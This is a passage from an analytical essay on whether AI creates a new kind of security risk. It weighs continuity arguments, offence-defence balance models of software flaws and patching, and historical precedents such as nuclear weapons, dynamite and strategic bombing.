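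In *Making Sense of AI Dread*, Barrett (2026) extends this suspicion from officials to AI companies. He thinks chief executives who talk of catastrophe are misdirecting the public by speaking as bystanders to a danger that someone else should prevent. The suspicion is reasonable, but an interest in exaggerating doesn't make a claim false. These executives had an incentive to oversell their products' progress, yet Todd found that they were closer to the truth than most of their critics. That supports their forecasts of what AI can do, though not necessarily their forecasts of disaster.

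A long run of false alarms doesn't show that the present alarm is false. Suppose the threat changes in kind in one year out of fifty, and officials sound the alarm in 95% of those years and 90% of the others. Hearing the alarm should then raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the threat has changed from 2% to about 2.1%. Warnings that come almost every year carry almost no information, so the sensible response is to leave the estimate roughly where it was and look for better evidence.

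Mueller's averages have a different weakness, because most of the deaths he counts happened on a single day, 11 September 2001. The same calculation a year earlier would have shown terrorism to be far less deadly. Averages are a poor guide when rare events cause most of the deaths, so the long-run record of war is a better test than any one decade.

Reports of particular events deserve more weight than general warnings because investigators can check them. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) collects headlines about a single Anthropic report. According to the report, Iran used the company's AI to target American warships, and Yemen's Houthi movement used it to try to build ballistic missiles. These claims fit continuity better than the headlines suggest, because the users were a state and an organised armed movement that had been building weapons for years.

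### Skill, politics and distance

New weapons have often changed war less than people predicted. The political scientist Stephen Biddle offers an explanation in *Military Power* (2004), where he argues that battles depend mostly on force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1918 the best armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while their own guns suppressed enemy fire, and holding reserves far behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. Weapons have become far more lethal since then, but mostly against troops who don't use these methods.

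He compared battles in which the side that technology seemed to favour lost. In March 1918, when trenches and machine guns supposedly favoured the defender, the German army broke through badly arranged British lines with almost no tanks. In July 1944, a deep German defence in Normandy stopped a British attack that had more than a thousand tanks and control of the air.

Biddle applied the same reasoning to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). Ukrainian forces broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022, but their offensive the following summer stalled in front of minefields and deep defences. Both sides had drones and precision weapons throughout, so the weapons alone can't explain why one attack succeeded and the other failed. He also didn't think heavy tank losses proved the tank obsolete. The British lost more than 30% of their armour on the continent in three days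 in that Normandy attack, but armies kept using tanks for the next eighty years.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, provide the best evidence for the other side. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they reported that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. This threatens the mechanism behind Biddle's theory as well as his examples, because the modern system works only if soldiers can hide. If cheap cameras cover every field and road for miles behind the front, and their operators can call in a cheap bomb on whatever they see, dispersal and cover may no longer protect even a skilful army.

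The same research also supports Biddle's argument. Watling and Reynolds found that between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best together with artillery. Soldiers adapted by jamming signals, digging deeper and moving in twos and threes, which looks like an extreme form of the modern system. By early 2025 drones had plainly changed how soldiers lived and died near the front, but it was much less clear that they had changed what it takes to win.

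Distance also limits what technology can do. In *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific* (2016), Biddle and the physicist Ivan Oelrich examined fears that Chinese missiles would drive American ships from the region. Missiles need something to find the ships, and the curve of the Earth limits radar's range. Radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres can detect a ship at most about 390 kilometres away, however good its electronics. Satellites can detect ships further away, but an enemy can attack them. Biddle and Oelrich expected China's control of the sea to extend only about 400 to 600 kilometres from its coast.

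But distance may protect less than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked air bases thousands of kilometres from the front, damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The drones were cheap, but the operation took a state intelligence service about a year and a half to prepare. The attack therefore supports Biddle's view that organisation is important, but it also shows how much damage a well-organised group can now do with simple equipment.

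Biddle's *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) applies a similar argument to militias and guerrillas, whose internal politics largely determine whether they can fight with discipline, so buying drones does not turn a gang into an army. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects small groups to conquer territory. However, the theory explains contests between fighting forces, and Joy and Bostrom worry about mass killing that involves no such contest, since someone who releases a virus does not need to hold territory.

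### What would count against continuity

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor named the speed of adoption as a measure to watch, because regulators might intervene too late if people quickly handed consequential tasks to AI. In 2025 they had seen no example of this. Criminals' rapid adoption of AI agents in the autumn of 2026 is arguably one, although the essay's argument about speed concerned businesses and public institutions.

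They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat trained people at either, that would undermine their belief that people with good tools can keep up with AI. They think their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which means automating the research that makes AI better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to test for this regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. If AI agents caused a catastrophe without smaller incidents beforehand, that would count against the claim that society gets warnings.

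By Mueller and Stewart's method, their charge of exaggeration would fail if attacks became so frequent or so destructive that the spending they criticise saved enough lives and money to justify its cost year after year. Biddle's argument would be seriously weakened if an army that dispersed, hid and defended in depth as well as any in history still lost repeatedly to a less skilful enemy with better machines.

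## The case for a temporary advantage to attackers

AI could give attackers a large advantage without creating a new threat regime, because the advantage might not last. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts that defenders will gain the upper hand in the long term, because tools that find flaws easily will make systems more secure. Until then, advanced attackers may use tools that defenders have not yet adopted.

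Slow adoption is one reason the same tools might help attackers first. But *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents models in which attackers can gain at first even if both sides adopt a tool on the same day and put the same effort into using it.

### Comparing attack with defence

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier than defending, even peaceful states have more reason to fear one another and to strike first. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) proposed measuring the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender's $1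 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. The higher the ratio, the safer the defender.

But the ratio may depend on how much the defender spends. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, it does not follow that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a contest success function, which economists use to relate what each side puts into a conflict to what the attacker gets out of it:

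Expected success of the attack = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, measured in money, soldiers or hours of work. Raising A and D together at a fixed ratio, such as one to one, shows the effect of growth. If the attacker's expected success rises, growth favours attack.

As both sides invest more, the advantage can shift first to the attacker and then to the defender. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because the attacker can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may stop the attack. The Maginot Line, France's chain of forts, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany invaded past the end of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

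Their model of a ground invasion works in a similar way. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten places, only one division fits at each, and the attacker loses twice as many troops as it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each place. The attacker sends its division to one of them, loses a fifth of it and gets 0.8 through. If each side has three divisions, the attacker strikes at three places and gets a total of 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at each place, which is enough to destroy any division sent there, so nothing gets through.

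When two countries both enlarge their armies, the attacker benefits at first because it can concentrate its forces at one point, while the defender has to spread its forces along the whole border. Later increases help the defender, because the border's length is fixed and the defender eventually has enough troops to cover it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

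### Ten software flaws

They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and the software's developers do not. A simplified version needs only one number. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw that the defender has missed is therefore:

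1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw independently with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is about 61% at p = 0.1, 94% at p = 0.5, 61% at p = 0.9 and 9% at p = 0.99. Two poor searchers tend to find different flaws, but when both search very well, the defender also finds almost everything the attacker does.

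Raising p from 10% to 90% leaves the defender no safer than when it started, and nearly all the benefit comes from the last few percentage points. The problem is worse in larger programs. With 1,000 flaws and p = 0.99, the attacker can expect to hold about ten that the defender has missed, and p would have to reach about 0.9999 to bring the chance of holding any down to 9%. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the supply of flaws in complex software as effectively inexhaustible. If that is right, the second half of the pattern, when defenders benefit, may be a long way off unless developers also change how they write software.

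Some changes to the assumptions help the defender. If both sides use the same AI model, they may tend to find the same flaws, and if they find exactly the same ones, the attacker never knows of a flaw that the defender doesn't. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, although they think it plausible that attackers gain first.

Defenders can also start earlier. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave more than 40 large technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If early access raises the defender's p to 0.9 while the attacker's is still 0.5, the attacker's chance in the ten-flaw example falls from 94% to 40%. It rises to 61% once the attacker's p also reaches 0.9, so a head start is valuable only if the defender uses it to get further ahead.

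Attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack. According to Just Security, they have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of discovered flaws, because exploiting one took skilled people a long time. If an attacker can use only one in twenty of its secret flaws, its chance at p = 0.5 is about 12% instead of 94%. Just Security warns that Mythos might exploit a flaw by itself within minutes or hours of finding it, which would remove much of this protection even if the number of known flaws stayed the same.

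### Slow repairs

So far the example has assumed that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Suppose that a share r of the fixes arrive before the attacker strikes. The chance that a given flaw is usable is then p(1 − rp), and the attacker's chance of having at least one of the ten becomes:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes arrive in time | 90% arrive in time | Half arrive in time |
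|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | Over 99% |

If one fix in ten is late, most of the defender's recovery disappears. If half or more are late, the defender does not recover, and better search tools help the attacker however good the tools become. The attacker's advantage is then temporary only if repairs also speed up.

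AI can also write fixes for the flaws it finds. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update published that October, describes a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. If a system had ten flaws, and an attacker had a 77% chance of finding each one while a defender independently had a 61% chance of patching it, the attacker would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one unpatched flaw. The best models have improved a great deal since then, but writing a fix is often quicker than installing it. According to the same update, the time available to deal with a flaw after its disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. A hospital may be unable to switch off its machines for maintenance that soon.

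Human review slows repairs further. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. An attacker can also hide a new flaw inside an apparent fix, and the paper cites research in which automated defences detected only about 62% of such tricks. Skipping human review would make repairs faster but less trustworthy.

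Delay matters even more if attackers multiply while a flaw stays open. Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw grows by 10% a day and defenders have a 20% chance each day of closing it. The expected number of attackers still active is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, each day, so it shrinks. If growth rises to 30%, the multiplier is 1.04 and the expected number grows without limit. Defenders still close most flaws within a week, but the few that stay open cause nearly all the damage.

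*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) derives a condition of this kind from a more detailed model. The growth rate of attackers has to stay below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits becomes unlimited. Speeding up one part of a defence may therefore achieve nothing if another part is slower.

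Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add with every software release. AI coding assistants can add more. Defenders can cover nearly all flaws only if they find them faster than developers create them.

### Missiles, drones and germs

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe conditions that are sufficient for attackers to gain a temporary advantage. Fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there, and a defender who invests enough must be able to cover every weak point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it is stopped at every weak point, and achieve something if it gets through at any of them.

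Missile defence probably breaks the condition about covering everything. If D interceptors face A missiles and the defender shares them out equally, the expected number of hits is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and that every missile that isn't stopped hits the ship it is aimed at. With ten missiles and ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average, and with a hundred of each, ten do. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors around it, but the interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were that many. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

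They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that the pattern could easily fail there. After a laboratory identifies a dangerous virus, people still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to billions of people, which is an extreme form of slow patching. A contagious pathogen also spreads from wherever the defence is weakest, so good protection in one country may not contain an outbreak in another. Defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air, would come closer to covering every weak point.

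Pathogens also raise the problem that the world might not survive the period in which attackers have the advantage. A 1% yearly risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe adds up to about 10% over ten years and nearly 40% over fifty. The model contains no dates, so it can't be used to estimate whether the period would last closer to ten years or fifty.

### Two assessments of AI in cyber conflict

Most attacks involve more than finding flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from earlier research that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. He added 48 claims about the character of such conflict and considered how AI at various levels of ability might change each one. He identified 44 expected effects but no overall direction, because AI would strengthen some advantages, weaken others and leave some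 unchanged.

Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when. Defence has to be reliable and involves more bureaucracy. But defenders design the networks, can watch what happens inside them and can prepare to recover. An intruder may also have to get past several defences in a row. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each, only about a third of attacks finish unnoticed. The ten-flaw example leaves this out because it treats one secret flaw as a success.

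Counting effects cannot show which side gains, and Lohn calls his evaluations preliminary, with each deserving its own report. His study is useful mainly as a warning against any single verdict, because outcomes may differ greatly between a bank with a round-the-clock security team and a small firm without one, or between a spy agency and a teenager using borrowed tools.

Withers thought that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it can monitor huge networks constantly and respond as fast as an automated attack. He gave three reasons why this might change.

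The first is the cost of running the best models, which bears directly on Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. Suppose that a thorough search costs $10,000 per program and that a company uses 1,000 programs. The company would have to spend $10 million to search them all, but an attacker can search just one for $10,000. The attacker can concentrate its money as the invading army concentrated its troops, and the company may never be able to afford to search every program with the best model. Withers notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. After three such years, the company could search everything with today's model for $10,000 or less, but by then an attacker might have a newer, more expensive model that finds what the old one missed.

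He also worried that AI might automate a whole attack, from choosing the target to doing the damage. Sophisticated cyber operations have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Cyber attacks would be much more useful to an army that could prepare them in hours.

His remaining worry was reliability. If a criminal's AI agent crashes a stranger's server, the criminal can try another, but a hospital may harm a patient if its defensive agent switches off the wrong machine. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar argument from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's NCSC, who said in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. This argument supports a temporary advantage for attackers if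 defensive tools become reliable enough to trust. But attackers will probably always have less to lose from a mistake, so part of the advantage could be permanent.

Direct contests between AI agents provide some evidence against an advantage for attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked one another's systems while defending their own. The paper found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept services running. This shows that attackers don't win automatically, but it is weak evidence that attack and defence are equally effective. Because the agents were equally equipped, the contests also don't show how an organisation without an agent would fare.

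The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, which research receives funding and what standards tools must meet. For example, defenders in critical industries find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality. If that is right, defenders could shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage, but it may not end by itself.

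### Doubts about the balance itself

Some scholars doubt that anyone can measure the offence-defence balance, and *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) surveys their objections. Critics say that nobody can observe how much an attacker would need to spend relative to what a defender has spent, and some prefer measures such as attackers' casualties for each defender killed. Scholars also disagree about what the balance should include. Counting only technology leaves out much of what decides wars, but adding geography, diplomacy and domestic politics makes the balance hard to test, because it can then explain almost any result after the event.

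Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics exaggerate the difficulty of measurement. Their ratio is clearest when an army has to take territory. It is much harder to apply to hacking. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations vary by six orders of magnitude. If one estimate puts the ratio at 3 to 1 and another at 3 to 1,000,000, the estimates don't show which side has the advantage.

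Historical evidence is another reason for caution. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology can occasionally favour one side, but that leaders' perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Blagden gives the balance a larger role. He argues that it doesn't cause conflict by itself, because states compete for political reasons, but that it affects whether a state that already wants to attack thinks it can succeed without unacceptable losses. So a technology that makes attacks easier may have a large effect where many people already want to attack, as criminal hackers do, but little effect where nobody does.

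Forecasts of the balance have a poor record too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe recall that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. They claim some foresight about the effects of having more of an existing weapon, but not about new kinds of weapon. Their model can therefore help predict the effects of AI that finds more flaws of familiar types, but it is of very little help with an attack that nobody has thought of. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, adds that armies will use new technologies in combination, which could blur the pattern, and asks how leaders' beliefs about the balance would affect it.

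### When a stronger offence does less harm

Even a reliable measure of the balance would not show how much harm to expect. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges the assumption that states are always worse off when attack gets easier. In its model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack, and the winner of a war permanently takes over the loser.

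States do best when defence is very strong, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, they have to spend more to deter each other, and eventually they fight. They do worst near the middle, where neither attack nor defence has the edge. Extra weapons affect the result most there, so both sides spend heavily on the war. Half of military operations there also end in stalemate, so a war takes two operations on average. When attack is very strong, extra weapons matter less, one operation usually decides the war, and the winner no longer needs an army to deter its rival. States' welfare therefore follows a U shape as attack gets easier, falling and then partly recovering.

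Bressler and colleagues see this pattern in Japan, where more than a century of war between local lords ended around 1600 after larger permanent armies and siege cannon made conquest practical. They caution that leaders have often started wars they expected to win quickly and then fought for years. They also caution that the recovery disappears if the losses from winning a war exceed the gains, as they probably would between nuclear powers. In the model, attacking would then remain a bad choice even if cyber weapons or AI made it easier, but the model leaves out accidental nuclear war.

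The result does not carry over well to terrorists and criminals. In the model, harm falls once offence is strong enough because one side wins and the fighting stops. A ransomware gang that breaks into a hospital doesn't take over the health service and keep other gangs out, so easier attacks can mean more of them. The model therefore gives no reason to expect this kind of harm to fall once attackers become strong enough, and any recovery has to come from better defence.

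## Nuclear weapons and earlier technologies as precedents

Nuclear weapons are the strongest candidate for a technology that has already changed the nature of security risk. Air University's *The Nuclear Revolution* quotes Winston Churchill, who said in 1955 that with the hydrogen bomb "the entire foundation of human affairs was revolutionized". Despite eight decades of evidence, scholars still disagree about how far he was right.

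### A weapon for averting wars

In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) argued that the atomic bomb was new mainly in the speed of its destruction, not the amount, since ordinary explosives and firebombs could ruin a city just as thoroughly. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later, a single aircraft did comparable harm to Hiroshima.

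Nuclear weapons made air defences inadequate even if they worked as well as before. Suppose a country shoots down 5% of the bombers on each raid. Over 30 raids, the attacker loses almost four-fifths of the aircraft it started with, which may be enough to end the campaign. But if every bomber carries an atomic bomb, the 95% that get through on the first raid can destroy the country.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A country that expected to lose its own cities would gain little by destroying its enemy's a few hours earlier. He wrote that the chief purpose of the military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

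Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, even if it wasn't certain. But he didn't expect the bomb to prevent war merely by existing, so he wanted the United States to make sure it could strike back after an attack. He also assumed the victim would know who had attacked, because there were only two or three great powers and he expected open hostility to come first. Generous and colleagues doubt that this assumption still holds for biological and cyber attacks.

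Robert Jervis developed the fullest version of the theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). If each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, neither can win, and a larger arsenal brings little advantage. Jervis called this condition, mutually assured destruction (MAD), a fact and not a policy, because both societies are vulnerable whether or not their leaders accept it. In a passage quoted in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, he expected the superpowers to stay at peace, have few crises, avoid pressing their advantages to the limit and find the status quo fairly easy to maintain. He also expected that political outcomes would not depend closely on the military balance.

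The political scientist Charles Glaser explains in the same roundtable why a superpower would find it hard to escape. Destroying tens to a few hundred targets is enough to bring down a society, and each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. If 200 warheads are enough, an attacker has to eliminate more than 98% of the other side's 10,000 in its first strike. Against an arsenal of 300, eliminating just over a third would leave fewer than 200, though these could still do terrible damage. Glaser therefore warns against applying the whole theory to small nuclear powers.

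### An arms race that should have stopped

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had enough weapons to meet Jervis's condition, yet the arms race continued. Brendan Green studied American records from 1969 to 1979 for *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which he summarises in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*. The United States built missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, planned for a long nuclear war, and used arms control talks to protect the technologies in which it led. Defenders of the theory usually blame military bureaucracies and politicians seeking contracts for their districts for this competition. Green found that senior policymakers wanted it, and that the bureaucracies and politicians more often resisted it.

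He thinks they had good reasons. In a dispute such as the one over Berlin, both sides may believe they are defending the status quo, so neither expects to back down. New technology might also end the nuclear stalemate. A leader who wrongly believes a nuclear war is winnable may stand firm in a crisis, while an opponent who correctly sees a stalemate gives way. Each side therefore has a reason to seem confident of winning, even if it isn't.

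Long (2025) argues in *Variable MADness* that mutual vulnerability lasts only while both sides can keep up. The CIA estimated that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was spending 16% to 18% of its GDP on defence, probably at least double the American share. Long argues that Soviet leaders feared they were losing the ability to retaliate. A reader replied below his post that the Soviet Union could easily have kept that ability, and that trying to match American forces caused the strain. This objection is serious because the ability to destroy a few hundred targets costs much less than parity. Green himself believes that the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did.

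Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that nuclear powers still race for better weapons and compete for allies and strategic territory, much as great powers did before 1945. Before nuclear weapons, countries such as Carthage faced annihilation and still went to war. And nuclear weapons have not always deterred attacks on countries that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

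Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, answer that Rome chose to destroy Carthage, whereas a general nuclear war would have destroyed countries such as Poland and Italy even if nobody wanted to punish them. They add that the theory concerns major war between nuclear powers, so Argentina's attack is not a counterexample. They also doubt that a policy is rational just because a government follows it for decades, noting that the United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and then reversed the policy.

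### Why the peace may have held

Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, defends Jervis's theory of the nuclear revolution by distinguishing what states should do from what they will do. He interprets the theory to mean that nuclear competition should wane, and that states that compete anyway will still be deterred. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. Perkovich says the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders. He also recounts how Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, used to tell Russian weapons scientists that his laboratory's real enemy had been Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory. The Russians would reply that they had had a similar rivalry at home.

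If the theory is only advice, as this defence holds, decades of arms racing cannot refute it, but the theory cannot explain the arms racing either. Green replies that advice still implies predictions, because if ignoring it is irrational, something irrational must explain why leaders ignored it. His argument is the stronger one, but his evidence is mainly about weapons, plans and negotiations, while the theory's most important prediction is about war.

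Avey (2023) points out in *Just Like Yesterday?* that the critics all accept that nuclear weapons have made major war between nuclear powers less likely. But they also argue that the stalemate is fragile and the competition fierce, which makes it hard to explain why no such war has happened.

Avey argues that leaders fear losing control of their forces, and that this fear grows in a crisis. In quiet times they know little about how their forces operate, so they compete freely. In a crisis, forces go on alert and begin to do things that leaders didn't expect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, an American spy plane accidentally strayed into Soviet territory. Leaders who had funded an arms race then became much more careful.

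The Kargil War of 1999, between India and Pakistan, is the only conflict that a widely used database counts as a war between two nuclear-armed states. Avey thinks it fits his argument because the fighting took place in a remote area, the two governments could communicate, and the limits were clear, so accidental escalation seemed unlikely. The explanation is plausible, but it needs a way to measure leaders' fear before anyone knows the outcome, because otherwise any outcome can be explained by assuming whatever level of fear fits it.

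When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Park (2026) argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* that nuclear weapons limit how far a war can escalate but make leaders more willing to start a limited one. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. One year's wars are weak evidence for it, particularly as India and Pakistan fought larger wars in 1965 and 1971, before either had nuclear weapons.

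### Destruction and behaviour

Craig and Amadae identify the distinction on which the dispute turns. "Nuclear revolution" can mean that states became able to do far more damage, far more quickly, which Lieber and Press do not deny. It can also mean that states began to behave differently, and this is where the two sides disagree. The five tests separate the two meanings:

| Test | What nuclear weapons changed |
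|---|---|
| Who can cause mass harm | Only governments can: nine states have the weapons. But a leader and a few officers can now do what once took an army of millions. |
| How much one act can do | One weapon can destroy a city, and a large exchange could end a civilisation. |
| What restrains actors | Fear of retaliation largely replaced defence. Its effect on anything short of major war is disputed. |
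| How much time defenders have | A long-range missile takes about half an hour. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. |
| Whether the old state can be restored | The world's stock fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, but the knowledge remains. |

Nuclear weapons clearly removed two old safeguards. A country could no longer count on shooting down enough attackers to save its cities, or on having months to mobilise after a war began. Losing both is enough to call this a change in kind, even if Lieber and Press are right that governments went on competing much as before.

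Nuclear weapons changed global security more gradually than the phrase "phase change" suggests. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949. Churchill recognized in 1955 that nuclear weapons had changed the nature of destruction, but Lieber and Press date mutually assured destruction, the stalemate that Jervis described, from 1965.

The first row of the table matters most for the present debate. A technology that gave thousands of unknown people power similar to that of nuclear weapons might create the same danger without the deterrence that may have kept the peace.

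### The banker who thought war was impossible

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, made a similar argument half a century before Brodie. In *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English edition of the last volume of a 3,474-page study, he argued that war between great powers had become impossible militarily, economically and politically. He meant that states could still start such a war, but that any attempt would be suicide.

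Bloch's argument began with the rifle. According to a review in The Spectator from November 1899, he reckoned that the rifles of his day were five times as deadly as the French rifle of 1870, and that the next generation would be forty times as deadly. He expected that soldiers would have to dig in and that neither army would be able to reach the other. Slippery Elm's *blàr anam* quotes a passage in which he predicted "a great war of entrenchments" and a growing strain on each side's resources. Russian military experts reviewed the work and recommended it for staff officers, though one general objected to his low opinion of the bayonet.

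Eurozine's *Overcoming war* concludes that the outbreak of war in August 1914 disproved his main thesis, but credits him with foreseeing the mass deaths in the trenches and the link between war and revolution. He was largely right about the technology but wrong about how people would respond to it. Governments went to war despite his warning, then borrowed, rationed and conscripted on a scale that kept them fighting for more than four years.

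Bloch's failure shows that leaders may not avoid a ruinous war. Brodie knew this, and observed that the horror of modern war should have been enough to prevent the Second World War too. But in 1914 a government could hope to win quickly, before the worst losses. Two countries that can each destroy the other in a day have much less reason for that hope.

### Dynamite, bombers and the digital battlefield

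Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and within twenty years some revolutionaries believed it had ended the state's advantage over the individual. Albert Parsons, an anarchist on trial in Chicago after a bomb killed policemen there in 1886, told the court that dynamite spread power and made everybody equal, and governments feared he was right. Dynamite is the closest historical parallel to the claim that small groups are gaining the power to kill on a mass scale, because mines, quarries and railway builders used it and anarchists printed instructions for making bombs.

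The anarchist attacks were frightening but small. A bomb in a Barcelona opera house killed about 20 people in 1893, and outside Russia anarchists killed perhaps 150 to 200 people between 1880 and 1914. Their most famous victims, including a French president, an Italian king and an American president, were stabbed or shot. Police forces began to cooperate across borders and governments restricted explosives, but people who feared far worse had mainly misjudged the technology. Ten times as much explosive damages only about 4.6 times the area, and one person can't carry enough to destroy a city. The case is therefore reassuring about weapons whose effects stay local, but not about a contagious pathogen.

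Between the world wars, many people expected bombers to destroy cities within days of a war starting. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. In 1937 British planners estimated that a German air offensive might kill 600,000 people in 60 days. They had extrapolated from a few raids on London during the First World War. During the Second World War, bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years.

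Baldwin was partly right. Brodie judged that even an inferior air force could usually get through if it accepted heavy losses. But each aircraft did far less damage than the planners had assumed, and radar and fighters increased the attackers' losses. Civilians took shelter, left the cities and returned to work, rather than panicking as many forecasters had expected. Brodie thought strategic bombing had influenced the war against Germany mainly through its effects on the ground campaigns.

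The forecasters' biggest mistake was about timing. By the 1950s, bombers with nuclear weapons could do much of what people had feared in the 1930s. Anyone who had concluded from the war that bombers were overrated would have been wrong just as the danger became real. Defenders had also gained from the delay. Brodie cites a naval estimate that the close-range anti-aircraft defences of America's older battleships became a hundred times as effective in the two years or so after Pearl Harbor. Before the attack, admirals had denied that aircraft were a grave threat and so had installed too few guns.

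The "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s was a forecast that sensors, computer networks and precision weapons were about to transform war. Officers and analysts made it after American forces defeated Iraq in 1991. Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, expected commanders to see almost everything of military importance across a battlefield 200 miles wide. An army that could see that much would be able to win quickly with fewer soldiers.

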